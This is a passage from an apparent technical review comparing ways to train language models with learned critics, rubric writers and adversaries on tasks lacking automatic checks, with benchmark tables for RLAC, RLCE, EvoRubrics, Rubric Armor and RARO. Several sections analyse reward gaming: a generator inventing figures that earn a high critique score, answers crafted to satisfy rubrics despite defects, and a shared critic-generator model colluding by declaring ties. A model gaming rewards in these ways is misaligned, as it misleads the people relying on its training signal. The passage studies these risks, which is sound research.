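The generator, critic and validator all start from Qwen3.5-9B, and the validator stays frozen. The critic quotes the suspect words from a response and restates the claim they make. As in RLAC's biography experiments, a separate check confirms that the claim comes from the response. The validator then judges whether the video frames and transcript, or the conversation, support the claim. The generator had the same evidence, so the validator is only a copy of the original model examining it again.

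The table shows averages over three training runs, except for the untrained models. The numbers for MOSEI and UR-FUNNY are F1 scores, which combine how many cases of each kind a model finds with how often it is right. The other numbers are the percentages of answers that a small GPT-5 model accepted.

| Method | IntentQA | MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 9 billion parameters | 55.25 | 64.86 | 63.11 | 44.72 |
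| Frozen copy judges each answer | 57.33 | 67.35 | 60.44 | 46.73 |
| Fixed criteria written before training | 55.60 | 65.03 | 64.72 | 56.45 |
| RLAC | 56.75 | 67.15 | 61.96 | 55.27 |
| RLCE | 58.48 | 70.93 | 69.46 | 75.38 |
| Untrained, 27 billion parameters | 56.44 | 65.14 | 70.28 | 76.63 |

RLAC improved the model on three benchmarks. On UR-FUNNY, the model got two or three fewer of the 224 test clips right, which is weak evidence of harm. But on every benchmark, at least one of the two simpler methods in the table scored higher. The trained critic therefore had no detectable benefit over asking the frozen model directly or giving it a fixed list of criteria.

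This is probably because errors in these tasks are often errors of interpretation. A response may correctly describe a speaker as smiling but wrongly conclude that she is pleased. The response passes if the critic flags the smile, but if the critic flags the conclusion, the validator has to answer the original question, which is no easier for it than for the generator. RLAC gained most on PrefEval, which is more like the biographies because the validator can check the response against the conversation that contains the preference.

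The exact numbers call for some caution because Ong and colleagues, who proposed a rival method, implemented the RLAC baseline themselves. They worked from the code attached to RLAC's conference submission but used GRPO instead of DPO. To save compute, they trained the critic on one objection per clip, or 600 in each round instead of about 4,600. They also trained RLAC on up to 32 frames per clip but tested it on no more than eight. Even with the smaller critic dataset, an RLAC run took about 30 GPU-hours. RLCE took roughly seven to nine, judging by the ratios they give for other baselines.

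Rerunning the same adaptation with the benchmarks' labelled answers as the validator would show how much of RLAC's weak result comes from the validator and how much from the other changes. Ong and colleagues don't report such a run.

### Comparing answers by observable evidence

RLCE, Ong and colleagues' own method, also relies on a frozen copy of the starting model, but it never asks that copy whether an answer is right. It works as follows:

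1. The generator answers a question four times, and the system merges answers that mean the same.
2. For each pair of different answers, the frozen model writes tests in both directions. A test is an observable fact that would be more likely if one answer were right than if the other were.
3. The frozen model marks each test as satisfied, not satisfied or unknown, without seeing the answers.
4. Each answer receives a score, and the highest-scoring answer gets a reward of 1 and the others 0. If there is a tie, the system asks for up to two more tests, and if they don't break it, no answer gets a reward.

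The score of an answer is the share of satisfied tests in its favour minus the share of satisfied tests against it:

$$V = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{t \in T^+} z(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{t \in T^-} z(t)$$

Here $z(t)$ is 1 if test $t$ is satisfied and 0 if it is not, $T^+$ and $T^-$ are the sets of tests for and against the answer, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of tests in each set, excluding unknowns.

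Suppose someone says "Nice job", and the generator's answers are split between praise and sarcasm. Two tests favour praise: the speaker smiles (satisfied), and someone has just finished a difficult task (not satisfied). Two favour sarcasm: the listener has just dropped a tray (satisfied), and the speaker's voice is flat (unknown). Sarcasm scores $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and praise scores −0.5, so the sarcastic reading gets the reward. Ong and colleagues use tone of voice to illustrate a good test, but the result here is unknown because their models receive no audio.

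A verdict based on a single test is barely more accurate than guessing. Going from one test to twelve raised accuracy from 54% to 69% on MOSEI and from 56% to 66% on UR-FUNNY. By the calculation above, the difference between right and wrong answers on MOSEI grows from 0.08 to 0.38. The adapted RLAC gives each response one verdict on one claim. If those verdicts are about as reliable as a single test, their low accuracy alone could explain much of RLCE's lead. Low accuracy also makes such a judge harder to audit, since distinguishing 54% accuracy from guessing takes about 600 labelled examples, compared with about 30 for 69%.

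RLCE's lead on IntentQA is within the variation between runs. On PrefEval, its lead comes almost entirely from preferences that users had picked from a list of options or only implied, where it scored 80% and 84% respectively. When users had stated a preference outright, RLCE scored 62%, with a standard deviation of ten points, while fixed criteria scored 65%. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model also beat RLCE on UR-FUNNY and PrefEval, so using a larger model would also have achieved those gains.

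Ong and colleagues also tried keeping the same tests throughout training. In single runs, this lowered the score from 71.7 to 69.4 on MOSEI, which has a fixed set of possible answers, and from 77.8 to 46.6 on PrefEval, where the generator writes freely. The model that wrote the tests was frozen in both cases. These results support the earlier distinction between a fixed critic and a fixed list of tests.

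RLCE uses no external checks, so it can't reduce their number. When all four answers are wrong, it can't detect this and rewards the best-supported one anyway. It also can't reliably correct the starting model's misreadings. When the frozen model, judging directly, preferred a wrong answer to a right one, RLCE reversed the order 50% of the time on MOSEI and 43% on UR-FUNNY. Still, agreement among answers is a worse guide. In a related experiment, training on the majority answer among 16 attempts cut the PrefEval score from 44.7 to 18.3.

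### Rewarding critiques that improve the next draft

A story or a research report doesn't have a small set of rival answers to compare, but a second draft can be better than the first. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) train a critic to give advice and reward the critic according to what the generator does with that advice.

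For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, and the generator makes a separate revision for each. A judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, reads the prompt, draft, critique and revision, then gives a score from 1 to 10 for whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. GRPO trains the critic on these scores. The generator then learns through DPO from pairs in which a judge that hasn't seen the critique prefers the revision to the draft.

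Judging only the revision would credit a useless critique whenever the generator improved the draft by itself, while judging only the critique would credit advice that the generator can't carry out. The table shows how well each reward worked with Qwen3-8B as the generator on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks scored by a language model.

| Critic used to train the generator | WritingBench |
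|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 72.33 |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | 75.41 |
| 8B, rewarded for better revisions | 75.63 |
| 8B, rewarded for convincing critiques | 75.18 |
| 8B, rewarded for the whole process | 75.96 |
| The same, updated along with the generator | 76.72 |

All of the critics helped, and the differences between them are small. Kim and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.1, but these measure variation between sets of texts sampled from the same trained model, not between repeated training runs. Human judgements support the ranking. On 36 of 50 prompts, three students preferred the generator whose critic kept training, and on five they preferred the one whose critic didn't.

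The critiques improved revisions even before the generator had learned from them. Revising a text without any critique raised its score by 0.97 points, revising with a critique of some other text raised it by 0.55, and revising with a critique of that text raised it by 2.78.

These results also include a critic that was trained first and then kept fixed, which RLAC's experiments did not test. The fixed critic led to a gain of 3.6 points, compared with 4.4 when the critic continued to be updated. The 0.8-point difference can't all be attributed to the updates, because the generator in that version also wrote new drafts between rounds, while all the drafts used with the fixed critic came from the untrained generator.

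This reward can't detect a false statement that improves the text. Suppose a critique of a report on heat pumps asks for concrete figures, and the generator invents some. The critique gets a high score because it identified a real weakness, the generator followed its advice, and the report became more specific. On a benchmark of research reports, the share of reference points that the reports contradicted fell from 1.15% to 1.03%. This gives no sign of growing inaccuracy, but the measure covers only the points in the reference.

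The method doesn't reduce external checking either. Training the critic on 6,000 prompts takes 24,000 revisions and 24,000 calls to a large judge, which doesn't look anything up. Where facts matter, a validator could look up only the claims that a revision adds.

### Criteria that change with the generator

In another approach, the second model writes criteria and a judge does the scoring. A fixed list of criteria stops being useful once most answers meet it, because those answers all get the same reward. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a criteria writer alongside the generator, using two sets of LoRA weights on one shared model. The criteria writer sees only the question, so unlike RLAC's critic, it can't target a fault in a particular answer.

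At each step, the generator writes four answers and the criteria writer four sets of criteria. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer against every set, and an answer's reward is its average score. The criteria writer's reward has four equal parts:

- how widely its criteria spread the scores of the four answers
- how different its criteria are from one another
- how closely they resemble reference criteria, which in these experiments come from HealthBench
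- how much the answers improve, according to the reference criteria, when the generator revises them using the new ones

The reward for spread doesn't depend on which answers score high. If two answers score 1 and two score 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 whether the high scorers are the best answers or the worst, so the reference criteria have to establish which answers should score higher. The reward for spread also gives no credit for exposing a weakness that all four answers share, because a criterion they all fail produces no spread.

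Ding and colleagues also tested a version without them. It rewards the criteria writer if revised answers do better on the writer's own criteria. The results below are for Qwen3-4B. HealthBench Hard comes from the same collection as the training data, and RaR-Medicine contains other medical questions. MT-Bench tests general conversation, and FollowBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

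| Version | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, second reply | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 6.44 | 38.8 |
| Fixed reference criteria | 27.8 | 42.2 | 4.01 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics with reference criteria | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.11 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without them | 34.0 | 41.7 | 4.84 | 34.5 |

In the last row, the score rose by ten points on questions like those in training and fell on everything else, including other medical questions. This makes doubtful Ding and colleagues' interpretation of the row as evidence that the interaction between the two models is a rich enough training signal by itself. Missing references can't fully explain the pattern, because training on the reference criteria as a fixed list had the same effect. Only the version that combined new criteria with the references improved every score.

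Every result comes from a single run, and the same judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored the answers in training and evaluation. Some of the gains may therefore be specific to that model's scoring. The criteria from the trained writer also don't reliably identify better answers elsewhere. On a benchmark of paired answers, they identified the better one 51.9% of the time, compared with 48.9% before training and 50% by chance.

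A confident medical error that the judge doesn't recognise would pass under any of these criteria. The method also takes more checking than a fixed list. Scoring four answers against four sets of ten criteria would take 160 judgements per question. The method can save the work of writing criteria for new questions, but the version that uses no references generalised badly.

### Criteria attacked before training

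Criteria can also be attacked and repaired before the generator starts training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with criteria that a language model wrote for a question. An attacker then tries to write a bad answer that meets all of them. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another model repairs the criteria. The system accepts the repair only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row bring no accepted change.

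In one example, the question asks for the capital of France, and the only criterion is that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but puts France in Asia gets full marks, so the fix is to add a criterion about the continent.

Yang and colleagues measured how often the criteria gave the better of two answers a higher score. Across nine test sets, accuracy rose from 70.1% with the original criteria to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best existing method. The attacker has to write an actual answer with deliberate defects. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects. On one benchmark, the lists grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the gain came mostly from better criteria. The gain can be small when a stronger model writes the criteria. With GLM-5.1, accuracy on that benchmark rose only from 85.4% to 86.3%.

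The repaired criteria also made better rewards. Training with them on 2,000 questions raised Qwen2.5-3B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best alternative. The stronger Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the best alternative. These win rates correct for answer length, so longer answers don't explain the gains.

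The criteria don't adapt to anything new once training starts. The attacker is a different model from the generator, so it may miss loopholes that the generator will find. A list of criteria also can't cover every false statement. Even after the repair, an answer could correctly place France in Europe and still say that Paris has 40 million inhabitants. A critic that reads the answer could flag that number, but it would still need a validator to confirm the error.

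During training, a judge checks every answer against every criterion, which is practical because the lists are short. The attacks add several model calls per question, but they run only once, and later training runs can reuse the result. None of this involves an external source, so if the judge that confirms defects is wrong, its mistake becomes part of the criteria.

### Expert answers as the standard

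Many tasks have good answers written by people, even if nobody can check new ones automatically. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use such answers to train a generator and a critic with a method called RARO. (The lead author is not the Cai whose corrections for noisy verdicts appeared earlier.)

In the simplest version, the critic reads one answer and guesses whether an expert or the generator wrote it. The critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess, and the generator gets a reward of 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for an expert's. This works while the generator's answers are recognisably worse than the experts'. As the generator approaches the experts' level, the critic has fewer differences to detect, and eventually its guesses are no better than chance.

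The guesses then become the generator's reward. Four equally good answers might earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, and GRPO would make two of them more likely and two less likely. These random updates are as large as the useful ones were at the start, so a generator that has reached the experts' level can drift away from it. Cai and colleagues observed unstable training with this version.

RARO instead shows the critic an expert's answer and the generator's answer to the same question and lets it declare a tie. The critic earns 1 for identifying the expert and $\tau_c$ for a tie. The generator earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and $\tau_g$ for a tie. If the critic declares a tie for all four of the generator's answers, they all earn the same reward, so GRPO doesn't update the generator on them. Showing the answers side by side wouldn't be enough without the tie option, because the critic would still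 have to guess between equally good answers.

The critic earns more by choosing than by declaring a tie only if its chance of being right is above $\tau_c$. If $\tau_c$ is 0.6, it should choose only when it is more than 60% sure. If $\tau_c$ is below 0.5, it should never declare a tie, since even a random guess would earn more on average. At 1, it could declare a tie every time without losing any reward.

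RARO uses one model as both critic and generator, which brings back the risk of collusion. The two rewards add up to 1 when the critic picks an answer, but they add up to $\tau_c + \tau_g$ when it calls a tie. If that sum is above 1, the model could get more reward by calling everything a tie. As with programs and tests, GRPO weakens this incentive. RARO also keeps all past answers and mixes them into the critic's training, so the critic doesn't forget how to recognise old mistakes.

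On Countdown, here a version of the Game24 puzzle, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained alongside a critic scored 13.7 percentage points higher than with the best other method that used no validator. Its score was close to that of a model trained with a real validator. On harder mathematics, the lead was 8.2 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. For poems, with GPT-5 as judge, the model's win rate against experts' poems was 19.1 points higher than the best alternative's.

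The Countdown result is weak evidence about tasks that nobody can check, because the critic can work out for itself whether an answer makes 24. It has no such check for poems and may rely on superficial signs of who wrote them. The poetry result is therefore more relevant to these tasks, although it depends on another model's judgments of the poems.

RARO can't catch an error that the experts also make. It can also penalise a good answer for differing from the expert's, because the critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer even when the generator's is better. Training needs no external checks, but people have to write an expert answer for each question. For many subjects these answers already exist, for example as highly rated answers on Stack Exchange.

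### What ties laboratory critics to the truth

Two AI companies have described critics they trained during large runs, and both still relied partly on known answers. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) deals with mathematical proofs, which can reach a correct result through faulty reasoning. The researchers trained a verifier on proofs that human experts had graded, then used its grades to reward a proof generator. Because a verifier can give the right grade while reporting faults that don't exist, they trained another model to check whether the reported faults are real.

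As the generator improved, people could no longer grade its hardest proofs quickly enough. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof, checked the faults it reported, and used the combined result as a new label. This saves experts a lot of work, but if every run misses a gap in a proof, the proof gets a false label, and the next verifier learns from it.

In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), the model acts as its own critic on open-ended requests, comparing its answers using written criteria. To keep these judgements from drifting, the developers continued to train the critic on results from tasks with checkable answers. This requires no new human labels for the open-ended requests, but it corrects the critic only on the checkable tasks. The critic could become better at recognising correct solutions without becoming better at judging stories, and results on the checkable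 tasks wouldn't show that.
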